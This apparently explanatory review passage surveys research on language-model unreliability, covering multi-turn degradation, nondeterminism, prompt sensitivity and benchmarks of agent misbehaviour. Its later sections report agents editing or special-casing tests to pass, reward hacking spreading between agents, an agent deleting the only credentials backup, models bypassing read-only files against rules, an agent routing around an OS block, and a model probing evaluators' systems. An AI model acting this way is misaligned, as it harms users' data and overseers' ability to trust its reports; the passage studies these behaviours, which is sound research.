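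They then averaged each measure over the instructions. The appendix to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* shows how the measures distinguish the two kinds of model described above. A model that solves six instructions out of ten every time, and never solves the other four, has an average and an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. A model that solves nine of the ten instructions in six or seven runs out of ten, and never solves the tenth, also averages 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

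On tasks scored only as right or wrong, a model that answers an instruction correctly in two runs out of ten gets an aptitude of 100 for it, so a high aptitude means only that the model can do the task sometimes.

### How much the conversations lost

Every model did worse in the conversations on every task. This table averages the scores of all the models that attempted each task.

| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
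|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Tool calls | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Maths problems | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

The paper's main result is an average relative fall of 39%. The averages in its results table drop by about 26 points, from 65.7 to 39.3. The introduction instead gives a 25-point drop, from 90% to 65%, which would be a relative fall of only 28% and doesn't match the averages in the table.

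Aptitude fell by 16%, from about 76 points to 65, while unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to 50. (A diagram in the 2026 version gives the fall in aptitude as 15%.) So good runs were somewhat worse in conversations than on complete requests, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The most capable models varied least on complete requests, but this advantage disappeared in conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unreliability rose from 13 points to 50, about the same level as much weaker models. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

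When all the pieces were in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average. Most of the loss therefore came from spreading the information over several messages rather than from rewording it and splitting it into pieces.

Each conversation opens with an underspecified message, but by the last message the user has stated every requirement. A model that still gives a wrong answer has departed from those requirements or lacks the ability to follow them. This failure is misalignment in the narrow sense, and it's also unpredictable because it happens in some runs and not others.

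Splitting a request across several messages doesn't always make the results worse. In the study's translation task, each message added two German sentences, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated about as well as when they got the whole document at once. This was because a new sentence didn't require changes to the earlier ones, whereas a single new fact in the snowball problem changes the answer.

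### How an early guess misleads the model

In the snowball problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. That is a loss of 8 an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 60 / 12 = 5 hours. The melting rate is given last, and until then the answer appears to be 60 / 20 = 3 hours.

A model given all five facts at once has no earlier answer to repair, but one that has already answered "3 hours" may try to repair that answer instead of starting again. It might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that Jay needs 24 / 20 = 1.2 more hours to replace them, for a total of 4.2 hours. But snowballs keep melting during the extra time, so Jay would have about 50 after 4.2 hours.

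The paper includes a real conversation of this kind. The simulated user asked Llama-3.1-8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries, without saying what he had baked. The model invented four pastries, including a chocolate croissant, and made up figures for them. It later worked out correctly that Andrew's 200 mini cinnamon rolls had 40,000 calories and his 300 mini muffins had 45,000. But by then the conversation was full of invented pastries and revised estimates, and the model's final answer was 45,000 instead of 85,000.

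The researchers propose four causes:

- **Answering too early.** On the Python and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average. Those in which it waited until the last fifth scored 64.4.
- **Relying on earlier attempts.** Answers got longer as conversations went on. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from complete requests.
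- **Neglecting the middle.** In summaries written after eight messages, 20% of the citations were to documents from the last message and 13% to documents from the first, compared with 8% for the second or third.
- **Writing too much.** On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10–50% higher than those with the longest. The researchers think that longer replies contain more assumptions.

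These correlations come from finished conversations, so they are weaker evidence than the main comparison. The rules of the experiment may also partly explain the figures for early answers. A conversation stops as soon as an answer is right, so a successful first attempt comes in the last message. If the team measured timing against each conversation's actual length, all such successes would count as late attempts.

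*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the second cause more directly. The researchers took finished conversations, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages the same, and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised scores by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. In a smaller set it raised them by 6.9 points, and by almost the same amount when the replacement text was as long as the original replies, so the gain there didn't come from shortening the conversation.

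A gain of 2.7 points is small next to the 26 points lost in the 2025 experiment, though the two experiments used different models. Deleting the replies also removes useful work, such as a correct intermediate result, so the gain may understate the harm from bad guesses. Li and colleagues therefore took 237 conversations that had produced worse results than the complete request and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the outcome, although most replacements changed nothing. With about six replacements per conversation, some would have helped by luck. To check for this, they reran conversations without edits on one model, Qwen3-14B, and the edited versions still did better on average.

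### Whether the model or the user is at fault

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that an early guess is a reasonable response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. They reject the idea that models are simply unreliable in conversation. The simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption, and the model treats the next message as confirmation. A real person who saw the answer "3 hours" might object at once that the snowballs melt.

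They split the chance of success into the chance that the model works out what the user means and the chance that it can then do the task. If a model solves clear problems 95% of the time but identifies the intended problem only 65% of the time, it succeeds in about 62% of conversations. They argue that larger models and better training can't fix the failure to identify the intended problem, because users leave out information and the model fills the gap with what an average user would want.

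This explanation is convincing for conversations in which the user never supplies the missing fact, but it doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain. In that experiment, the simulated user nearly always supplies everything before the model's last attempt, and models do well when they get the same information in one message. Liu and colleagues also cite a constant relative "degradation" of about 60% across models as evidence, but in the original results, about 60% is the share of performance the models kept.

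Training experiments also count against them. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) rewarded models for holding back an answer when they lacked information, and performance on the conversation test rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. *Found in Conversation* (2026), which trained small open models, concludes that this kind of failure is "largely closeable". The failures therefore seem to come at least partly from habits that models learn, although a user who objected to wrong guesses would probably help too.

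Results with real users could be better or worse than in the simulation. Real users can correct a mistake, but they also change their minds, forget to mention things and give up. The original researchers think their figures underestimate the problem. They tested only English-language tasks with checkable answers, so the results may not carry over to tasks such as writing fiction.

Since most people don't reveal one fact per message, the team also split 31 instructions into different numbers of pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with everything in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. The paper concludes that the number of pieces matters little once there are at least two. That's a fair description of GPT-4o-mini's results, but GPT-4o got noticeably less reliable as the number grew.

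### Newer models

Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average fall shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new test as comparing the conversation with the single message containing all the pieces, and the original fall on that comparison was about 36%.

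Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. Wizwand's *Multi-turn conversation performance on Average*, which collects benchmark results, lists DeepSeek's score as 94.7 for complete requests and 60.8 for conversations, a relative fall of 36%. The score of GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model from 2024, fell by 38%, from 86.9 to 53.6. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy losses of up to 65%.

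The study that replaced earlier replies also used newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The drop in performance from complete requests to conversations depended on both the model and the task, and a model's rank on complete requests didn't predict the size of its drop. In at least 977 of 2,989 comparisons, the model did clearly worse in conversation. So a company that switches models because of scores on single prompts can't assume that the new model will also do better in long chats. The experiments on omitted requirements found that an update can also make defaults worse.

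### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the variation

The obvious response to variation between runs is to turn down the temperature. The temperature T changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the software picks one:

new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) / (the sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all tokens j)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Lower values make the most likely token even more likely. In the earlier example of a program with a 60% chance of starting in JavaScript and a 40% chance of starting in Python, the chance of JavaScript rises to 69% at T = 0.5 and 84% at T = 0.25. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always picks the most likely token, here JavaScript.

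Laban's team tested 40 instructions at three temperatures, with 20 runs each. The table shows GPT-4o's unreliability in points. A language model simulated the user and had its own temperature setting.

| Version of the request | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 17.8 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 20.2 | 17.8 | 5.8 |
| Conversation, user at T = 1 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 31.8 |
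| Conversation, user at T = 0 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 29.7 |

Setting the temperature to zero removed most of the variation when the request was complete. In conversations, about 30 points of variation remained even when both the model and the simulated user were set to temperature zero.

Rounding and batching, described earlier, leave some variation even at a temperature of zero. Engineers used to blame rounding combined with parallel processing. If many parts of a chip add to the same total at once, the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding, depends on which part finishes first. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' objection that a typical run of a language model usually contains no such additions. The main cause is changing batch size. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the computation can be perfectly repeatable for any given batch.

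Fixing the random seed doesn't remove this variation, because the seed controls how the software picks tokens, while rounding changes the probabilities it picks from. Thinking Machines got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. With new code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all the runs matched but took roughly a third more computing time. Providers of serving software have begun to adopt such code, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

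The format in which the computer stores numbers also affects how much a model's output varies between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. FP16 keeps more digits but covers a narrower range. When the number of graphics processors changed, the probability of the leading token varied about 4 to 11 times as much with BF16 as with FP16.

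These differences are tiny, and most don't change the text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that they hardly affect tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but matter for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model has more than one plausible way to continue. At temperature zero, they change the text only when the most probable tokens are nearly tied.

A long text contains many places where this could happen. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing between runs, a 200-token reply would have an 18% chance of containing at least one change, and five such replies would have a 63% chance. In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so a single different word in the first reply could lead the model to ask about melting in one run and answer "3 hours" in another. The researchers say this build-up of small differences is why lowering the temperature helps so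 little in conversations.

### Changing the words

Even if a model always gives the same output for the same prompt, two people who want the same thing will write different prompts and may get different results. Researchers measure this effect by giving a model the same test questions in several wordings or layouts and comparing its accuracy.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the best-known figures, which come from older models. In a 2024 study, Sclar and co-authors found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in details such as capital letters, spaces and separators. Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. Mizrahi and co-authors compared paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, using more than 6.5 million test cases.

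*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, such as a comma or a line break, could still shift accuracy by 30 points.

But part of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 prompt templates on six sets of questions, and found that much of the variation came from rigid scoring. Suppose the right answer is B, and the model writes "B" with one template and "the second option" with another. A program that accepts only the letter marks "the second option" wrong, although a person would accept both. Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models cope with rewording better than people had believed.

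The variation is still a problem for a developer whose program needs the letter B, as the researchers' scoring program did. But the older figures probably overstate the problem for someone who reads the answers.

The gap between the best and worst wording also tends to grow with the number of wordings tested. Suppose wording shifts a model's accuracy by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected gap is then about 6 points between two random wordings, 16 between the best and worst of 12, and 25 between the best and worst of 100. A 25-point gap in a large study may therefore correspond to an average change of about 6 points when a user rewrites a prompt once.

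The control in the conversation experiment reworded every request, so it also tested how sensitive 2024 and 2025 models are to wording. Small models such as Llama-3.1-8B kept 86–92% of their performance, while several of the strongest kept nearly all of it. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises earlier work that also found larger models less sensitive. The averages hide some large changes on individual tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 100.4% of its performance overall, but its score fell from 93.9 to 81.5 on database queries and rose from 45.6 to 53.3 on table captions.

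*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* also describes a finding by Cao and co-authors that even strong models can do much worse with some wordings, and that it's often hard to predict which ones. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on a Taylor expansion, a standard way to approximate how a function changes when its input changes slightly. In this explanation, the change in the output depends on how different the two prompts are to the model and how strongly the output responds to such differences. Users can see neither quantity, and two sentences that mean the same to a person may be very different to the model.

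### Repeatable outputs can still surprise people

Unreliability, as Laban's team measures it, is only one part of unpredictability. In their worked example, the model fails the same instruction in all ten runs. Every run gets the same score, so the model's unreliability on that instruction is zero. A user who expected the model to succeed would still be surprised, and running the prompt again wouldn't help.

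Variation from wording is also separate from variation between runs. Suppose someone asks for a "short" email three times and gets 80, 100 and 120 words, while a colleague asks for a "brief" one three times and gets 180, 200 and 220. The variance within each group is about 267, and the variance between the group averages (100 and 200 words) is 2,500, so the choice of adjective accounts for about 90% of the total variance. If temperature zero made every run return the average for its wording, it would remove the other 10%, but the two colleagues would still get emails of very different lengths without knowing why.

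*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) divides variation in a similar way. A good assistant's responses should vary a lot with what the user wants and only a little with how the user phrases it. The paper calls a strong response to phrasing "articulation sensitivity" and points out that it can be unfair, because some people have more trouble than others finding wording that works. *Brittlebench* (2026), which covers leading commercial models and open ones, separates the effect of wording from the difficulty of the questions, since a model may give varying answers to a question just because it is hard.

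Users also expect some outputs to vary. Someone who asks for a birthday poem expects a different poem each time and may be happy with any of them, so a score for variation between runs would overstate how unpredictable the output is to that person. To test whether users can foresee what a model will do, researchers would have to ask them to predict the output before the model answers, then compare the prediction with the result.

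## Tests of models and agents given a clear request

If a user asks for a TODO app with due dates and the model builds one without them, the model has failed to follow a clear request. Researchers study misalignment in this narrow sense by giving a model a request that a reasonable reader would understand, in a setting where the task is easier to finish by doing something other than what the user meant. Their results depend partly on who decides what a reasonable reader would understand.

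### The Genie coefficient

In July 2026 Schneier and Raghavan proposed a standard measure for such failures, the Genie coefficient. It would show how far an AI's actions depart from its user's request. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

The two forms of genie behaviour are named after old stories, and both can appear in a single botched task. The Dionysus genie, named after the god who let everything King Midas touched turn to gold, satisfies a strange reading of the request. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change the user's phone number. The golem genie uses unacceptable means. To get its user a concert ticket, it might pose as millions of buyers in the online queue and crowd out everyone else.

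Schneier and Raghavan compare their reasonable-person standard with how courts consider a defendant's intent. Under their proposal, users would be responsible for the plain intent of their requests, and a departure from that intent would count as the AI's misbehaviour.

A test would put agents in an isolated copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that can't be completed honestly. Testers would score the two forms separately and together, judge each agent by its worst behaviour, and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. An agent that orders the wrong $5 coffee ten times would then score better than one that buys a plantation once. Testers would also run the same model in several harnesses to learn which limits prevent it from misbehaving.

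An agent that refused every task or never stopped asking questions would get a perfect score on a test that only counted genie failures. Suppose one agent refuses all 100 tasks in a test, while another completes 95 properly and two by unacceptable means. Most users would prefer the second agent unless those two failures were disastrous, so Schneier and Raghavan say that testers shouldn't measure genie behaviour in isolation. They don't say how to combine it with a measure of useful work.

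The Genie coefficient is still only a proposal, with no formula or results. One commenter on the essay objected to blaming the AI, arguing that a builder who knowingly uses unreliable steel can't excuse a collapsed bridge by pleading good intentions. That objection is about liability, and the builder would still need to know how often the steel fails. Another commenter expected lawyers to fight over the words "reasonable meaning". A third doubted that a walled-off copy would stay isolated, and pointed to an incident that same month in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

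Another reader argued that tests can cover only a tiny fraction of what an AI might do, and that models may recognise when someone is testing them. The limited coverage is a particular problem for a score based on worst behaviour. An agent that does something terrible in 1% of runs has a 10% chance of doing it at least once in 10 runs and a 63% chance in 100. Agents' scores would therefore be comparable only if testers ran each agent the same number of times.

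### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created the benchmark *ImpossibleBench* by altering the automatic tests in two sets of programming tasks so that the tests conflicted with the written instructions. For example, the instructions might call for a function that recognises prime numbers, while an altered test requires it to report that 7 isn't prime. The researchers told agents that the instructions took priority, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions, for instance by editing the test or adding a special case for the number 7.

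They altered the tests in two ways. A one-off change replaces one expected answer with a wrong one. A conflicting change keeps the right answer and adds a wrong one, so a program can pass both tests only by cheating. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, cheated in 76% of one-off cases and 54% of conflicting ones. The 54% figure is better evidence of misalignment, because an agent that sees only a wrong answer may honestly conclude that it has misread the instructions.

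GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of one-off cases in the other set of short, self-contained problems. Those results came from the strictest of four prompts, which told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On the conflicting version of the short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest. For o3, another OpenAI model, the rate fell from more than 85% to 33%.

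The loosest prompt required the agent to follow the specification and also pass all the tests, which was impossible, so the 92% partly reflects a contradictory request. The strictest prompt was clear on this point, yet GPT-5 still cheated in more than half of the conflicting cases from real projects. Its rate on those cases fell from 54% to 9% when the researchers let agents end a task by asking for a human. Much of the cheating therefore depended on a set-up that kept returning failed work and gave agents no way to decline.

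All the models in that experiment are from 2025. A newer benchmark, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), plants detectable shortcuts in computer tasks so that software can identify cheating without relying on the judgment of a person or another model.

### How often newer agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, in December 2026. In the tracker's reward-hacking test, agents work through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The company reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

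*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's broad definition of cheating, which covers tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of reusable files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent behaved like a golem in Schneier and Raghavan's terms, because it had freed the space.

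| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Like average success rates, these figures don't show whether a model cheats in every run of a few scenarios, which users could learn to avoid, or occasionally in every scenario.

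Small differences in the table may also be due to chance. Faisal notes that the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is wide but can't explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this means outsiders can't check whether each request was clear on the point where the agent failed. The company says it pays for its public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

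The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters within set rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a shortcut to the goal that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. One model, given a task that a configuration error had made impossible, tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems and set off a security alert.

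The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, with 475 runs each. Gaps of two or three points between models could easily be due to chance in samples of that size. The rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's, because the tasks differ and AISI also counts failed attempts.

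More capable models don't consistently cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found in 2025 that they generally did, but AISI saw no clear trend in 2026 and concluded that a developer's training methods matter a good deal.

Other tests forbid a particular tool. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. One told the models to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution. The harshest listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% without a rule to 8.5% with the harshest prompt, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that prompt. Four models cheated more when told not to, but each model made only 23 attempts per prompt, so one extra case raises its rate by about four percentage points.

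Cheating also makes a model look more capable than it is. Without a rule, the models in that study passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Checking only for a pass would have overestimated their success by more than half.

### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also go wrong by adding steps the user never requested, even if it doesn't game any check. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested this with 500 harmless tasks and about 7,500 runs. They call an action overeager if it changes something or reads sensitive material without explicit or implicit authorisation from the prompt. Because authorisation can be implicit, a reasonable reader still has to judge what a request allows.

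In one task, the user asks a coding agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of some passwords and other credentials. A careful assistant would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents tested deleted the backup.

Each task came in two versions that differed only in whether they included a block stating what the user had agreed to. Without that block, the rate of overeager runs for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. This resembles the effect of leaving out restrictions in AM-Bench, but here the agents had no special tools for breaking the rules.

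The harness affected how often agents overstepped more than the model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rates, 0.2–4.5%. However, the scoring doesn't count whether an agent finished its task, so a harness that often stopped halfway would also score well. Schneier and Raghavan's warning about agents that refuse or ask too much applies here.

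Lim and Neo (2026) tried to make such tests more realistic in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had another model play the user from there. In one set of tests the user asked only "how" and "why" questions, so the agent had no reason to change anything. Moonshot's Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of 100 cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the user asked why a program carried on silently after an error, Kimi K3 agreed with the implied criticism and changed three files. In another case the user asked how feasible a change would be, and DeepSeek replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already made the change.

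Some developers ask "why is this slow?" as a polite way of saying "make it faster", so a few of these edits might have been welcome. A human grader and the judge model agreed on seven of ten sampled cases. The other three involved edits to comments or documents, which the human didn't consider real changes. The study's rules counted these edits as changes, so the rates would be lower by the human's standard.

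In another set of tests, the agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Without instructions about such files, the three models bypassed the protection in 87–94% of cases. When the project's instructions said not to edit read-only files or change their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed it, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 cases. At least some of those were deliberate in the ordinary sense, since the model had quoted the rule in its reasoning.

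Public complaints suggest that users are more familiar with overreach than with test gaming. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking, and rated 78.8% as causing minor harm or none. Nobody has verified the reports, and users can spot a deleted file more easily than a program that passes its tests for the wrong reason. A smaller catalogue, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Neither collection shows how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident.

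### How training can reward the appearance of success

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. When the reward comes from an automatic check, the check tests only the result. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey of reward hacking that a correct answer therefore earns the same reward whether the model worked it out or guessed it and invented reasoning to support it.

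The survey calls this compression, because a goal with many parts becomes a single score. Outputs of very different quality can get the same score, and training then favours whichever is easiest for the model to produce.

The difficulty of a task strongly affects which behaviour training reinforces. Training encourages a behaviour roughly in proportion to its frequency times its reward. Suppose a model fixes an easy bug properly in 60 attempts out of 100 and fakes a pass in 5. If both earn the same reward, training reinforces the proper fix 12 times as often as the fake. On a hard bug, the model might manage a proper fix only once in 100 attempts and still fake a pass in 5, so training reinforces the fake five times as often. A developer who trains a model on problems slightly beyond its abilities may therefore be teaching it to fake success, unless the checks can distinguish fakes from proper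 fixes.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that as models become more capable, they will move from surface tricks, such as longer answers, to exploiting the judge's weaknesses and finally to altering the tests themselves. AISI found no trend with capability, which is some evidence against a simple version of this hypothesis.

*ImpossibleBench* shows the behaviour that this hypothesis predicts, since many models produced a passing result instead of following the user's stated instructions. But the experiment compared finished models without varying their training, so it can't identify the cause. A conclusive test would train two copies of a model, only one with a loophole in its reward, and then give both the same clear requests. Faisal mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 that comes closer to this. It found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more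 seriously in other ways.

What an agent reads while it works can also lead it to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. The agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. No training took place between the two problems, so a high rate of cheating isn't proof of a flawed reward, though training may still explain why the models were so ready to follow the example.

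Training might encourage overreach too. Lim and Neo report that Moonshot suspects Kimi K3's excessive initiative comes from its training on long tasks. That would make sense if the reward depended on finishing the task, because an agent that stopped to ask might never finish.

### Whether to blame the prompt or the model

When an agent takes a step that nobody requested, the fault may lie in the prompt, because the user could have ruled the step out, or in the model, because a sensible assistant would have known not to take it. Several of these studies changed only the instructions, which shows how much of the behaviour a fuller prompt would have prevented.

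| Test | With the looser prompt | With the more explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code oversteps the task (Qu and colleagues) | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro get around a read-only file (Lim and Neo) | 87–94% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 does the same (Lim and Neo) | 87–94% | 13% |
| 22 models cheat on cybersecurity tasks (Kouremetis) | 33.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5 cheats on short programming problems (Zhong and colleagues) | 92% | 1% |
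| GPT-5 cheats on real software projects (Zhong and colleagues) | 66% | 54% |

More explicit instructions prevented most of the behaviour in most of these tests, so the looser wording was one of its causes. The model may still be at fault when the wording is loose. A cleaner who throws away someone's only passport can't excuse it by saying that nobody had forbidden it, and much the same applies to an agent that deletes the only copy of a password file. The model is at fault in any case for behaviour that continues after a clear rule, such as Kimi K3's 13%.

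The read-only files are harder to judge. People sometimes lock a file on purpose, but a file can also become read-only by accident, and a developer might reasonably unlock it to finish a job. Two of the three models stopped unlocking files once the instructions explained the restriction, so they had probably treated the lock as accidental. The prompt was incomplete, but it would have been safer for the models to ask first.

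Both answers are also plausible for an incident that the programmer Simon Willison described in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (June 2026). Willison noticed a stray horizontal scroll bar in a web application. He gave Claude Fable 5 a screenshot and told it to look at dependencies (other software the application relies on) to help "figure out why there is a horizontal scrollbar here". Then he left his computer.

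He came back to find browser windows opening by themselves. The agent had started a local copy of the application, tried several browsers and built a web page to recreate the fault. It had changed one of Chrome's display settings and later restored it. When the operating system blocked one way of finding a browser window, the agent found another way to take its screenshots. It also edited the application's page templates so that the right dialog box would open, and wrote a small web server to collect measurements. Partway through, a safeguard switched the session to another Anthropic model, Opus, which used the same methods to find and test a two-line fix. At full price the session would have cost about $12.

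Those who blame the prompt can point out that Willison set no limit on tools, time or spending, and let the agent do anything he could do from the command line. A developer usually has to reproduce a layout fault to explain it, and every step the agent took served that purpose. A human colleague might well have opened a browser and edited a test copy too.

The model arguably went beyond the request, since Willison had asked for an explanation and suggested where to look. A colleague would probably have checked whether it was worth the trouble before writing a web server to investigate a scroll bar. Lim and Neo's rule counts every file that an agent edits, creates or deletes while answering a question as a failure, so the session would have failed several times.

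The first answer fits most of the steps better. They were relevant to the request and did no reported damage, and Willison found them fascinating. His main worry was how much harm such a resourceful agent could do if somebody slipped it malicious instructions. The step the agent took after the operating system blocked it is harder to defend, because a careful person might have stopped to ask. But the block may have been a default setting rather than Willison's own decision. Whether $12 was too much for a two-line fix depends on what the fix was worth to him, which the agent couldn't have known from the prompt.

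## Studies of people using generative models

An experimenter who deletes a requirement from a prompt knows exactly what is missing. Researchers who study ordinary use have to infer what people wanted by reading chat logs, watching them work or asking them afterwards, but they can see how people behave when writing their own requests.

### How often requests leave something out

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) examines a random sample of 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model judged whether each query was missing an important fact, making it hard to answer well. More than 23% were. One person asked for places to park near 72nd Street but didn't name the city. Another wrote that they didn't know why a friend barely talked to them any more, so they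 couldn't have supplied the missing fact in a longer prompt.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much higher figure. It used a language model to label 500 queries from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, and more than 75% were labelled underspecified. This study and the earlier one used different collections and different definitions. In the newer study, a query counted as underspecified if giving a concrete answer required guessing the user's intent. Three quarters of the queries also had more than one valid answer. Someone who wants a name for a blog may be happy with any of a hundred, so many of these requests are open-ended without being underspecified in any way that matters.

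The 23% figure is closer to the definition used here, because it covers only omissions that should affect the quality of the answer. At that rate, someone who sends ten unrelated queries has about a 93% chance of leaving something important out of at least one. But neither team could ask the people who wrote the queries what they wanted. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable judges may disagree without knowing the user's goal, and expect a higher rate among beginners, since many OpenAssistant users had experience with prompting.

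### How models and users respond

Herlihy's team also found that GPT-4 mostly answered the queries directly, even when they lacked something important, although it hedged and asked questions somewhat more often the more serious the gaps were. The researchers suspect this comes from training in which people rate one reply at a time. A clarifying question looks unhelpful to such a rater because its benefit appears only in the next reply.

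*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of logs. It compared 55,344 conversations from WildChat and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat, both of which used OpenAI models, with 490 from the MultiWOZ data set, in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini gave each message one label, such as a correction, a clarification or a follow-up.

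| Measure | Chatbot as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User messages that correct the assistant or restate the request | 23% | 7% |
| User messages that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant messages that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant messages that give more than the user reasonably asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |

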